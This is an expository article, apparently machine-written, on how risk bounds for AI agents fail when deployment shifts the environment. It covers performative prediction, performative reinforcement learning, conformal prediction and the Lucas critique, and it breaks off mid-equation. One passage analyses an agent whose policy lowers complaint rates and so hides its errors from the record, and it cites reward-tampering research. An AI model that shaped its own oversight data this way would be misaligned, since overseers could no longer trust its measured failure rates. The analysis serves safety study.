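# Risk bounds for AI agents that change their own environment

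## What a fixed-model risk bound assumes

A risk bound is an upper limit on the probability of some harm, or on its expected size. "The chance that this robot injures someone during a shift is below 1%" is a risk bound, and so is "at most one in a thousand of these payments will go to the wrong account". Engineers can calculate a bound from a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, or they can run the system many times, count the failures, and use statistics to put an upper limit on the failure rate. The second method relies on a data distribution, which is how likely each possible case is to occur. A fixed-model risk bound assumes that the model or distribution will not change.

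AI agents can violate that assumption because their surroundings respond to what they do. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions over many steps, such as sending messages, placing orders or steering a vehicle. People who deal with a negotiating agent learn how it bargains, firms rewrite their procedures around it, and text it wrote ends up in the data its developers later use to check it. Endogenous distribution shift is a change in the data or the environment that the deployed system itself causes. Whether a bound still holds after such a shift depends on what went into the calculation.

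### Bounds computed from a model

Control engineers describe a system by its state, the list of quantities that matter for what happens next. In *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2008), Abate, Prandini and colleagues used the heating of a building as their running example. The state there is the temperature of every room and which heater, if any, is on. An action is an input the controller can apply, here a command to heat one room or none. A policy is the rule the controller uses to choose an action based on the current state. The transition kernel gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

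In the heating example, most of the kernel comes from one equation per room. The next temperature equals the present one, plus the heat exchanged with the neighbouring rooms and the outside air, plus the heater's contribution if it is on, plus a random disturbance with a bell-shaped distribution. A second part of the kernel gives the probability that a switching command takes effect, which lets the engineer include delays and faulty switches. The model treats the outside temperature, the rates of heat loss and the spread of the disturbance as constants.

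Abate and colleagues compute the probability that every room stays within a chosen temperature range for a whole period. The kernel, the policy and the starting state together determine this probability uniquely. The computation works backwards from the last step, where the probability of success is 1 for states inside the safe range and 0 for states outside it. One step earlier, a safe state gets the average of the last-step values over all possible next states, weighted by the kernel, and an unsafe state gets 0. Repeating this back to the starting time gives the probability for every starting state.

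Many tasks have a goal as well as a danger. The reach-avoid probability is the probability of reaching a target within a set time without entering an unsafe state. *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2010), published in the journal *Automatica*, treats the choice of a policy for such tasks as a decision problem, and Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, give a compact statement of the backward calculation. Write $S$ for the safe region, $G$ for the target inside it, $K$ for the transition kernel, $\pi$ for the policy and $T$ for the number of steps. Then $v_T(x)$ is 1 if the state $x$ lies in $G$ and 0 otherwise, and for every earlier step

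$$
v_t(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x \text{ is in } G,\\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is outside } S,\\ \int v_{t+1}(x')\,K(dx'\mid x,\pi_t(x)) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

The integral averages $v_{t+1}$ over the possible next states $x'$, and $v_0(x)$ is the reach-avoid probability from the starting state $x$.

A toy case makes the procedure concrete. A delivery robot stands in a corridor with a loading dock at one end and a staircase at the other. It can drive fast or slowly, and the kernel consists of two rows:

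| Action in the corridor | Reaches the dock | Stays in the corridor | Falls down the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Drive slowly | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% |

Suppose the robot's policy is always to drive fast and it has three steps. With one step left, its chance of reaching the dock is 0.6. With two steps left, the chance is 0.6 + 0.39 × 0.6 = 0.834, because the robot can arrive at once, or stay in the corridor and try again. With three steps left, it is 0.6 + 0.39 × 0.834, about 0.925. The chance of a fall within three steps is about 1.5%. If the robot always drives slowly, the same calculation gives a 66% chance of arriving and a 0.2% chance of falling.

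The recursion is exact, but it needs a value for every state, which becomes unmanageable when the state has many dimensions. Engineers therefore often look for a certificate, a function that proves a bound without solving the whole recursion. One common type, the barrier certificate, assigns every state a score of at least 0 and every unsafe state a score of at least 1. If the expected score rises by at most $\beta$ per step while the system is safe, then the probability of entering an unsafe state within $T$ steps is at most the starting score plus $T\beta$. With a starting score of 0.01 and an expected rise of 0.0005 per step, the bound over 100 steps is 6%. Chen, Li and Yin prove, working backwards from the last step, that the certificate's bound is never below the exact failure probability from the recursion. The expected rise in the score is an average over the same kernel $K$, so the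 certificate relies on the same model as the recursion.

This also holds when the controller is a neural network, whose behaviour is hard to analyse directly. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network alongside the controller as a certificate, called a reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. To guarantee a 99% chance of success, the certificate must be nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in every unsafe state. Outside the target, it must also fall by at least some fixed positive amount per step on average wherever its value is at most 100. By a classical inequality, the certificate then has at most a 1% chance of ever climbing from 1 to 100, and the average fall ensures that the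 system otherwise reaches the target.

The average in that last condition is over a disturbance distribution that the engineer specifies in advance. This distribution, the equation of motion and the controller together determine the probabilities of the next state, so the certificate uses the same kind of kernel as the recursion. Žikelić and colleagues obtain a guarantee with no time limit, which is stronger than a guarantee for 100 steps but requires the kernel to stay the same for as long as the robot runs.

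### Bounds computed from data

Often nobody can write down a credible kernel, for example for how customers reply to an email, so the analyst tests the system instead. If the system fails with some unknown probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ trials without a failure, the analyst can rule out values of $p$ large enough to make that result too unlikely.

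If 3,000 trials produce no failures, solving $(1-p)^{3000}=0.05$ gives $p \approx 0.001$. If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials, so 0.1% is a 95% upper limit on the failure rate per trial. The 95% describes the method, which will set the limit below the true rate in at most 5% of the cases where it is used. One failure in the 3,000 trials would have raised the limit to about 0.16%.

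Small risks accumulate over an agent's sequence of actions. If each step carries a failure risk of 0.1%, the probability of at least one failure in 100 steps is $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%. To bound the 100-step risk at 1% with the same method, the tester would need about 30,000 clean single-step trials. Testing whole 100-step tasks saves little effort, since it takes about 300 clean tasks, or about 30,000 steps.

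This example assumes that the trials are independent and that each step in use has the same chance of failure as a trial. If the 3,000 trials were really 300 situations, each repeated ten times with the same result every time, they would count as only 300 trials and the limit would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. If the agent meets harder cases in use than in testing, the 0.1% limit no longer holds, however many trials the developer ran.

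Conformal prediction takes any predictor and builds around each prediction a set that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, called the coverage. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use for autonomous systems such as cars and robots. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the developer trains a predictor on one part of the data and sets aside another part, the calibration data. For each calibration case, the developer computes a score that is large when the prediction was poor, such as the distance in metres between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions.

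Suppose there are $K$ calibration cases and the acceptable probability of a miss is $\delta$. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets the threshold to the score at position $(K+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up. For a new case, the prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at most the threshold. With 999 calibration cases and $\delta$ = 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 metres, the prediction set is a circle of radius 0.8 metres around the predicted position, and a robot that stays outside the circle will avoid the pedestrian's true position at least 95% of the time.

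The proof ranks the new case's error among the 999 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the probability that it is among the 950 smallest is 950 in 1,000. The proof works however good the predictor is and whatever shape the data take, though a poor predictor produces a large circle. Very small miss probabilities require many calibration cases. For $\delta$ = 0.1% the developer needs at least 999, and with fewer the rule gives an infinite threshold, so the circle covers everything and is useless.

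The argument does need the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability stays the same when their order changes. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards from a well-shuffled deck, although each card affects what can come next. Scores are not exchangeable when the cases drift over time, because the newest case then differs systematically from the earlier ones, and the claim about its rank fails. Even with exchangeability, the 95% is an average over all possible calibration samples and new cases, so pedestrians who run may fall outside the circle much more often than those who walk.

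### Two ways to measure a change

If the distribution does change, the analyst needs to know by how much. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For an old distribution $P$ and a new one $Q$,

$$
\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |Q(A)-P(A)|,
$$

where the supremum, in effect the maximum, runs over all events $A$. Any particular event, such as a failure, is one of those in the supremum, which gives a bound almost immediately:

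$$
Q(A)=P(A)+\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big)\le P(A)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).
$$

The probability of an event under the new distribution exceeds its old probability by at most the total variation distance.

Under this inequality, a small shift in the distribution can multiply a small risk limit many times over. The 3,000 trials gave a limit of 0.1% per step. If the distribution of each step moves by a total variation distance of 0.01, which a casual observer would probably miss, the limit rises to 1.1%. If the shift is as unfavourable as possible at each step, the failure risk over 100 steps rises from 9.5% to about 67%. An actual shift might do much less damage, since the change may fall on outcomes unrelated to failure, but the distance alone doesn't show whether it does.

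Wasserstein distance depends on how far outcomes move. It is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a room is always at 20.0 degrees and then, after some change, always at 20.1, the Wasserstein distance between the two temperature distributions is 0.1 degrees. The total variation distance is 1, its highest possible value, because the event "warmer than 20.05 degrees" has gone from impossible to certain.

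The example also shows why a small Wasserstein distance does not by itself limit the probability of an event with a sharp threshold. It does limit harm that grows gradually. If moving an outcome by one unit changes the harm by at most $c$, then moving the probability mass by the plan that moves it the least on average changes the expected harm by at most $c$ times the Wasserstein distance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same distance in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* to define an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions any of which may be the true one. Their set contains every disturbance distribution within a chosen radius of a nominal one, and they look for a policy whose guarantee holds for all of them. They note that earlier methods based on dynamic programming, the backward calculation described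 above, typically take the disturbance distribution as known.

### New states under an old kernel

A controller always changes which states a system visits. A working heating system keeps a building near 20 degrees most of the time, while the same building without it might spend the winter near 5. The two temperature distributions hardly overlap, so the total variation distance between them is close to 1. When an engineer puts the new policy into the recursion of Abate and colleagues, the average runs over different next states, but the recursion still gives a correct probability for that policy because the way rooms lose and gain heat has stayed the same.

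When the delivery robot switches from slow to fast driving, the distribution of its position after one step changes by a total variation distance of about 0.31. An analyst who knew only that the robot falls in 0.1% of steps when driving slowly could use the inequality to conclude that it falls in at most about 31% of steps when driving fast. That bound is correct but too loose to be useful. An analyst who has the kernel can look up the fast-driving row of the table and find that the rate is 1%. This advantage depends on the kernel being accurate for the actions that the new policy favours. If engineers estimated the table from a robot that nearly always drove slowly, the row for fast driving is based on few observations.

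Test data give no risk figure for a policy that was not tested. The 3,000 failure-free trials sampled the policy and its surroundings together, so the 0.1% limit may no longer hold after a developer changes the policy, even if the surroundings stay the same. The pedestrian circle may also lose its guarantee if a new policy takes the robot to busier streets than those in the calibration data.

The model-based calculation also fails when the transition kernel changes. Suppose warehouse staff notice how quickly the robot clears the corridor and begin to leave pallets there. Fast driving now ends in a fall in 3% of steps and leaves the robot in the corridor in 37%, so the chance of a fall within three steps is about 4.5%. An engineer using the old table would still calculate 1.5%, and trying other policies in the formula would not reveal the difference.

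## How an agent's policy changes the distribution

The warehouse staff who left pallets in the corridor were reacting to the robot's driving policy, and their reaction changed the kernel. Deployment can undermine a risk bound in several other ways, and the remedy depends on the cause. The differences show up in the formula for the probability of a complete run. Write $x_t$ for the state at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action, $\rho$ for the distribution of the starting state and $\pi(a\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $x$. Then

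$$
P^{\pi}(x_0,a_0,\dots,x_T)=\rho(x_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid x_t)\,K(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t).
$$

A failure is a set $F$ of runs, such as those in which the robot falls down the stairs, and a risk bound has the form $P^{\pi}(F)\le\delta$. A new policy always changes the factors $\pi(a_t\mid x_t)$. The bound becomes unreliable when deployment also changes the kernel $K$, the record the analyst uses to count failures, or the set $F$ itself.

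### Actions that pass through a known kernel

If a new policy changes only its own factors, the backward calculation still gives a correct probability, as in the heating example. An engineer can sometimes manage without a kernel, using the log of an older policy. Suppose the delivery robot has logged 3,000 steps in the corridor and chose fast driving at random in a tenth of them. If three of the 300 fast steps ended in a fall, the estimated risk of always driving fast is 1% per step, with a 95% upper limit of about 2.6%, although nobody has run that policy. For longer runs, the engineer weights each logged run by the ratio of its probabilities under the new policy $\pi'$ and the old policy $\pi$:

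$$
\frac{P^{\pi'}(\text{run})}{P^{\pi}(\text{run})}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi'(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}.
$$

The unknown kernel cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Statisticians call this method off-policy evaluation, and it works only if the kernel is the same under both policies.

### Other parties respond to the policy

Staff may change their habits if they see the robot speed past on every trip, but not if they see it once a day. The same fast step from the same state then has a 1% chance of ending in a fall under a policy that seldom drives fast and a 3% chance under one that always does. The kernel $K$ now depends on the policy and is written $K_\pi$ (many papers write $T$ and $T_\pi$). The factor $K_{\pi'}/K_\pi$ no longer cancels from the ratio, and the old log contains no information about $K_{\pi'}$.

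*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes how a well-designed experiment can mislead in this situation. In its example, a company has a self-driving car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving does better because the reduction in accidents outweighs the longer trips. The company then deploys cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn this and cut in front of them, as people have reportedly done to timid automated cars on real roads. Trips take much longer than in the experiment, and part of the safety gain disappears.

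A toy problem from the same paper illustrates the error. An agent repeatedly chooses between A and B, and the rewards depend on the probability $p$ with which its policy chooses A. The average reward is $10p$ for A and $5+10p$ for B. B's reward is always 5 higher, so every randomised comparison favours B. Yet an agent that always chooses B has $p=0$ and gets 5 per round, while an agent that always chooses A has $p=1$ and gets 10. Bell and colleagues think most real settings are only partly like this, since most of a car's surroundings, for example, react to what the car does and not to its policy.

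### Performative reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a transition kernel, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which gives later rewards less weight. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let both the kernel and the reward depend on the deployed policy. One of their examples is recommender systems, which change who uses a platform and how they use it.

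Their notation separates the policy that is running from the policy to which the environment has adapted, which is also useful for risk. Let $R(\pi,\pi')$ be the probability of failure when $\pi$ runs in an environment that has adapted to $\pi'$. An analyst who tests a candidate $\pi$ while an older policy $\pi_0$ is in general use measures something close to $R(\pi,\pi_0)$, but the risk after full deployment is $R(\pi,\pi)$. For the fast robot with three steps to reach the dock, $R(\pi,\pi_0)$ is 1.5% and $R(\pi,\pi)$ is 4.5%.

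Mandal and colleagues call a policy performatively optimal if it earns at least as much reward in the environment it creates as any other policy would earn in its own. They call a policy performatively stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment the first one creates. A developer who retrains a stable policy on fresh data can keep the same policy, so the environment stops changing and a bound measured there still applies.

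A stable policy is not always the best one. In an example with a single state, action $a$ pays $\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta$ and action $b$ pays $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$, where $\theta$ is the share of the time that the policy chooses $a$ and $\varepsilon$ is small and positive. Always choosing $b$ is stable and pays $\tfrac12$ per step. Choosing $a$ 25% of the time pays $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/8$ on average, but a learner in that environment would earn more from $b$ than from $a$ and drift back to always choosing $b$.

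The main theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable policy. The kernel and the reward must change only a little when the policy changes a little, and the learner must subtract a penalty that favours spreading its visits evenly over states and actions. With ten states, $\gamma=0.9$, a reward that does not depend on the policy and a kernel sensitivity of 0.01, the theorem requires a penalty coefficient of about 1.9 million. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the resulting policy would hardly depend on the reward. Retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The experiments on this are grid-world simulations in which a second agent responds to the first by a smooth rule that the researchers chose.

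*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the theory to state spaces that can be infinite, and *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends it to corrupted data. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the earlier extensions all aim for stable policies and so get less reward than they could. All these results concern average reward. A stable policy can have a high probability of failure, so a risk bound still requires measuring $R(\pi,\pi)$.

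### An environment that depends on earlier deployments

Mandal and colleagues assume that the environment takes on its new form as soon as the policy changes. People usually adjust more slowly. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, therefore let the kernel $P_t$ in round $t$ depend on the current policy $\pi_t$ and on the kernel and reward of the round before:

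$$
P_t=\mathcal{P}(\pi_t,\,P_{t-1},\,r_{t-1}).
$$

Suppose the robot switches to fast driving, and each week the chance of a fall per fast step moves 40% of the way from its current value towards 3%. It starts at 1%, reaches 1.8% after one week and 2.3% after two, and is still only 2.7% after four. An analyst who measured the rate only after one week would report 60% of the eventual risk. If the robot then went back to slow driving, some pallets would remain for a while, so the slow policy would be more dangerous than before the experiment. The risk now depends on the whole sequence of deployments $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t$, so a policy no longer has a single risk value.

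Rank and colleagues assume that the influence of the previous environment fades by at least a fixed proportion each round. Under this assumption, a policy that stays in place leads to the same final environment whatever came before it, so a bound for that environment makes sense. The assumption rules out changes that never fade, such as staff avoiding the corridor for good after one bad accident.

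### Influence over the measurements

An agent can also invalidate a bound without changing the kernel, by changing what the analyst sees. If $p$ is the true failure rate and a failure under policy $\pi$ enters the record with probability $q_\pi$, the analyst estimates $q_\pi\,p$ instead of $p$.

The owner of a customer-support agent might learn of wrong answers only when customers complain. After 3,000 conversations without a complaint, the usual calculation gives a 95% upper limit of 0.1%, but this limits $q_\pi\,p$, the rate of wrong answers that lead to complaints. If customers complain about half of all wrong answers, the upper limit on the error rate $p$ is 0.2%. If a new policy ends every conversation with an apology and a small credit, and customers then complain about only a tenth of wrong answers, the same record is compatible with an error rate of up to 1%.

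Calibration data can also leave out the cases with the largest prediction errors. Suppose a robot tends to lose sight of pedestrians who swerve, and the developer drops those cases because they have no final position to compare with the prediction. If the dropped cases are 4% of the total and have the largest errors, a circle around the predicted position that covers 95% of the remaining cases covers only about 91% of all pedestrians.

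*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021) examines when an agent has a reason to interfere with its reward function or the function's inputs. The support agent can affect the complaint record without such a reason, because any policy that discourages complaints reduces the number recorded, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Opponents and changes of rules

Warehouse staff don't want the robot to fall, but a fraudster does want a payment agent to fail. If $\sigma$ is the opponent's policy, the risk that matters is the worst case over everything the opponent could do,

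$$
\sup_{\sigma}P^{\pi,\sigma}(F),
$$

whereas a test measures $P^{\pi,\sigma_0}(F)$ for the opponents who happened to turn up. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses a third of the games against opponents who choose at random. An opponent who knows the policy will choose paper and win every time. Choosing uniformly at random also loses a third of the games, but it does so against every opponent, so that bound survives deployment.

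Game theorists study a version of this problem called a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses the response that is best for itself. Mandal and colleagues cite results showing that computing the leader's best policy is intractable in general. This is one reason they model the environment's response directly instead of deriving it from other people's goals.

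Institutions can respond by changing the definition of failure. Imagine a purchasing agent whose developer has shown that at most 0.1% of its orders break the company's rules. The agent often splits large purchases into several orders below £500, which need no signature. The finance department notices and bans split orders. The agent and its suppliers behave as before, but the set of failures has grown from $F$ to $F'$, and

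$$
P^{\pi}(F')\le P^{\pi}(F)+P^{\pi}(F'\setminus F),
$$

where $F'\setminus F$ contains the runs that count as failures only under the new rules. If 2% of the orders are splits, the limit rises to 2.1%. The developer's original calculation is still correct for the original rules, which nobody now applies.

### Classical control and the indifferent plant

Classical control theory assumes that the kernel of the plant, the physical system under control, does not depend on the controller's policy, as critics sometimes point out. For example, a heater gives off the same heat whatever rule switched it on.

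The assumption has a useful consequence for controllers that see only noisy sensor readings and have to infer the state. Suppose the controller remembers all its past readings and actions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is now in state $x$ is

$$
P^{\pi}(x\mid\text{readings, actions})=\frac{c_\pi A(x)}{\sum_{x'}c_\pi A(x')}=\frac{A(x)}{\sum_{x'}A(x')}.
$$

Here $A(x)$ adds up the kernel and sensor probabilities of all the histories that end in $x$, and $c_\pi$ is the probability that the policy would choose these actions given these readings. The policy never sees the state, so $c_\pi$ is the same for every $x$ and cancels. The probability of each state given the log is therefore the same whichever policy produced the log. Control theorists call this policy independence, and it is the subject of Hans Witsenhausen's 1975 paper *On Policy Independence of Conditional Expectations*.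 Gupta and Murray, in *Lecture Summary*, list it among the facts that make the standard problem with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise easy to solve.

The cancellation fails if the kernel is $K_\pi$, because $A(x)$ then also depends on the policy. It can also fail with a fixed kernel when several controllers have different information. Suppose a night robot can close a gate, and a day robot sees only the gate. Spills happen on 10% of nights. If the night robot closes the gate only after a spill, a closed gate means there was a spill. If it closes the gate every night, a closed gate leaves the probability at 10%. The gate works the same way in both cases, but the day robot's correct inference depends on the night robot's policy. Control theorists call this dependence signalling, and Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018) explain in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric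 Information* that it is why methods for one controller do not carry over to many.

Witsenhausen showed in 1968 how hard such problems can be, using a two-step example whose best controller is unknown, according to Gupta and Murray. In *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, Zhu and Başar (2026) study longer versions in which every controller except the last follows a linear rule. In a three-stage case, they found three local minima of the cost, and the lowest one changes abruptly at two values of the initial variance. A slight change in that variance can therefore require a very different policy, even though the physics is fixed and fully known.

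Like the day robot, people around an AI agent see its actions and draw conclusions about its policy. An engineer who models these people as controllers can keep the physical kernel fixed and put the dependence on the policy in their beliefs. If she models them as part of the plant, the plant's kernel depends on the policy. So the claim that the plant's kernel doesn't depend on the policy holds for heaters, but control theorists have long studied systems that contain observers.

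They have also studied controllers that affect their own data. In dual control, an action both steers the system and determines how much later measurements will reveal. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, give an example in which a sensor reports only whether a quantity is positive or negative. The reading is most informative when both results are equally likely, and a hard push in either direction makes it so predictable that it reveals almost nothing. They use the example to refute half of an influential 1974 theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse. According to that half, treating the best estimate as the true state is optimal only if actions don't affect how much later measurements reveal. In dual control, the designer knows how the sensor works and can calculate this effect in advance. The owner of the support agent, by contrast, doesn't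 know how often customers would complain under an untried policy.

### Writing the response into a larger state

A control theorist can object that $K_\pi$ is unnecessary, because enlarging the state always produces a kernel that does not depend on the policy. The staff react to the robot through their memories, habits and expectations. If the state includes these as a variable $e$, the pair $(x,e)$ has a fixed kernel $\bar K(x',e'\mid x,e,a)$. If people can read the agent's instructions before it has done anything, the policy itself can go into the state, with $\bar K(\cdot\mid x,\pi,a)$ defined as $K_\pi(\cdot\mid x,a)$.

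Engineers routinely add variables to the state to put a problem into standard form. Tavafoghi and colleagues do this for several controllers that learn of each other's observations and actions only after a delay of $d$ steps, by adding the last $d$ observations and actions to the state. This works because the added variables are limited in number and the system records them.

The same move is possible for whole deployments. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) study predictive models whose deployment changes the data, and they acknowledge that any such problem can be turned into a reinforcement learning problem. In the version described in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), each action deploys a complete model. At the extreme, the state is the entire history. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems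 with Arbitrary Dependence* takes this approach and proves that agents can learn to act well in certain environments, roughly those in which they can recover from early mistakes, but risk bounds often concern mistakes that allow no recovery.

The larger state is hard to use in practice because the backward calculation needs a starting value for $e$, and nobody records what a warehouse's staff expect of a robot. An analyst who can list every possible value of $e$ may be able to use the worst one. For example, if the corridor can only be clear, with a 1% risk, or cluttered, with a 3% risk, she can safely assume 3%. But she would know about the cluttered corridor and its risk only after some policy had caused the clutter.

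This is a problem even if $e$ is visible. A robot that drove fast in a tenth of its steps never led the staff to leave pallets, so its log contains no steps in a cluttered corridor for estimating the larger kernel. Mandal and colleagues face the same difficulty, because in each round the learner gets data only from the environment that the current policy produced. Their finite-data result needs an extra assumption about how much those data overlap with what the learner has to evaluate. Treating each policy as a single action does not help, since a robot with two speeds in each of 20 places has $2^{20}$ policies, more than a million, and each deployment tests only one.

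Perdomo and colleagues avoid the general framework for a related reason. They say it discards the structure that makes their problem tractable. They instead assume that similar models lead to similar distributions, so data from one deployment are informative about nearby models. How much the distribution differs between similar models depends on how people react, and an analyst has to estimate this from past deployments or assume it.

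The objection is therefore mathematically correct, and it is useful when the added variables are recorded and have already taken the values that the new policy will produce. Otherwise, the kernel is fixed but the engineer doesn't know its entries.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had the same problem when they used statistical models to choose government policy, as Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). The equations in these models summarise how households and firms make decisions, and those decisions depend on the policy people expect. Changing the policy therefore changes the equations.

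Suppose unemployment equals 5% minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expected. As long as the central bank aims for 2% inflation and people expect 2%, the data will fit the equation "unemployment = 6% minus half of inflation". An official using this equation will conclude that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%. But once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%. The equation was accurate under the old policy, and Lucas accepted that such models could forecast well in the short term. Expected inflation is the hidden part of the state here, and the old policy kept it near 2%, so the data could not show what would happen when it changed.

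Lucas's remedy was to model what a policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and to derive behaviour under each policy from that. For the delivery robot, the analyst would model why staff put pallets where they do, then calculate where they would put them if the robot always drove fast. In one model, staff might choose the emptiest space, and in another, the space nearest the door. Both models could fit every observation from the months of slow driving and still give different risks for fast driving.

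## Performative prediction and retraining

Both models of the warehouse staff fitted the months of slow driving, yet they predicted different risks for fast driving. Perdomo and colleagues avoid choosing between such models by relying on their assumption about similar models. They study what happens when a developer keeps retraining on the data that the last model brought about. Their standard example is a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. Applicants with a high predicted risk pay a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default.

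### The distribution map

A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how wrong the model is about a case $z$, such as one applicant's finances together with whether that person later defaulted. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}$ assigns to each $\theta$ the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ of the cases that arise when that model is in use. The bank doesn't know this map, but it can deploy a model and collect cases from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the cases it brings about:

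$$
\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).
$$

The parameters appear twice because they affect both the predictions and the data. The decoupled performative risk allows a different model in each place:

$$
\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta').
$$

$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')$ is the average loss of $\theta'$ on the data that $\theta$ brings about. It corresponds to $R(\pi,\pi')$ for policies, except that the model that shaped the data is now the first argument. The performative risk is $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)$.

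Performative optimality and stability mean the same as they did for policies, with low loss in place of high reward. An optimal model minimises $\mathrm{PR}(\theta)$, and a stable model $\theta_{PS}$ minimises $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta_{PS},\theta')$ over all $\theta'$. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check. The bank deploys the model, fits a new one to the resulting cases and sees whether it gets the same parameters back. To confirm that a model is optimal, the bank would need to know how well every other model would do on the data that its own deployment would produce.

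The theory also needs a limit on how strongly the data react. The map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

$$
W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta'))\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert,
$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance and the right-hand side contains the ordinary distance between the two lists of parameters.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a biased coin. Coins come in two types, $X=+1$ and $X=-1$. The model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the forecast's effect. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. In the bank example, heads is a default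 and $X=+1$ marks an applicant who looks risky.

Let $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.2. The bank starts with $\theta=0$, which gives everyone a forecast of 50%. The risky type then defaults 70% of the time, and the best model for these data has $\theta=0.20$. Once the bank deploys it, the risky type defaults 74% of the time. Retraining on the new records gives $\theta=0.24$, and deploying that model raises the rate to 74.8%. Each round of retraining sets $\theta_{t+1}=\mu+\varepsilon\theta_t$, so the parameter runs 0.20, 0.24, 0.248 and approaches the stable value $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)=0.25$.

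The performative risk works out as $\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, about 0.33.

| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast for the risky type | Actual default rate | Loss on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best before deployment | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

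The optimal model's forecast of 83% is too high, but it moves the probability of the outcome further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to forecast. Retraining would lower the forecast, so the optimal model is not stable.

Suppose that before deploying the first model, the bank reports its expected loss on the old records, 0.21 at $\theta=0.20$, as an upper limit on the loss after deployment. The loss after deployment is 0.194, so the limit holds. If $\varepsilon$ is $-0.2$ instead, outcomes move away from the forecast, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app has predicted to be clear. The risky type then defaults 66% of the time, and the loss is 0.226, which exceeds the limit. The total variation distance between the old and new data is 0.04 in both cases, so a bank that knew only the size of the shift would have to allow for an increase in loss.

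### Why retraining converges

The coin settled because each correction was a fifth of the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining behaves this way in general if the loss has two properties. The first is joint smoothness: the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most $\beta$ when the parameters or the case move by one unit. The second is strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upwards everywhere, so that its slope rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the discount factor in reinforcement learning.) Write $G(\theta)$ for the model that retraining produces from the data of $\theta$. Then

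$$
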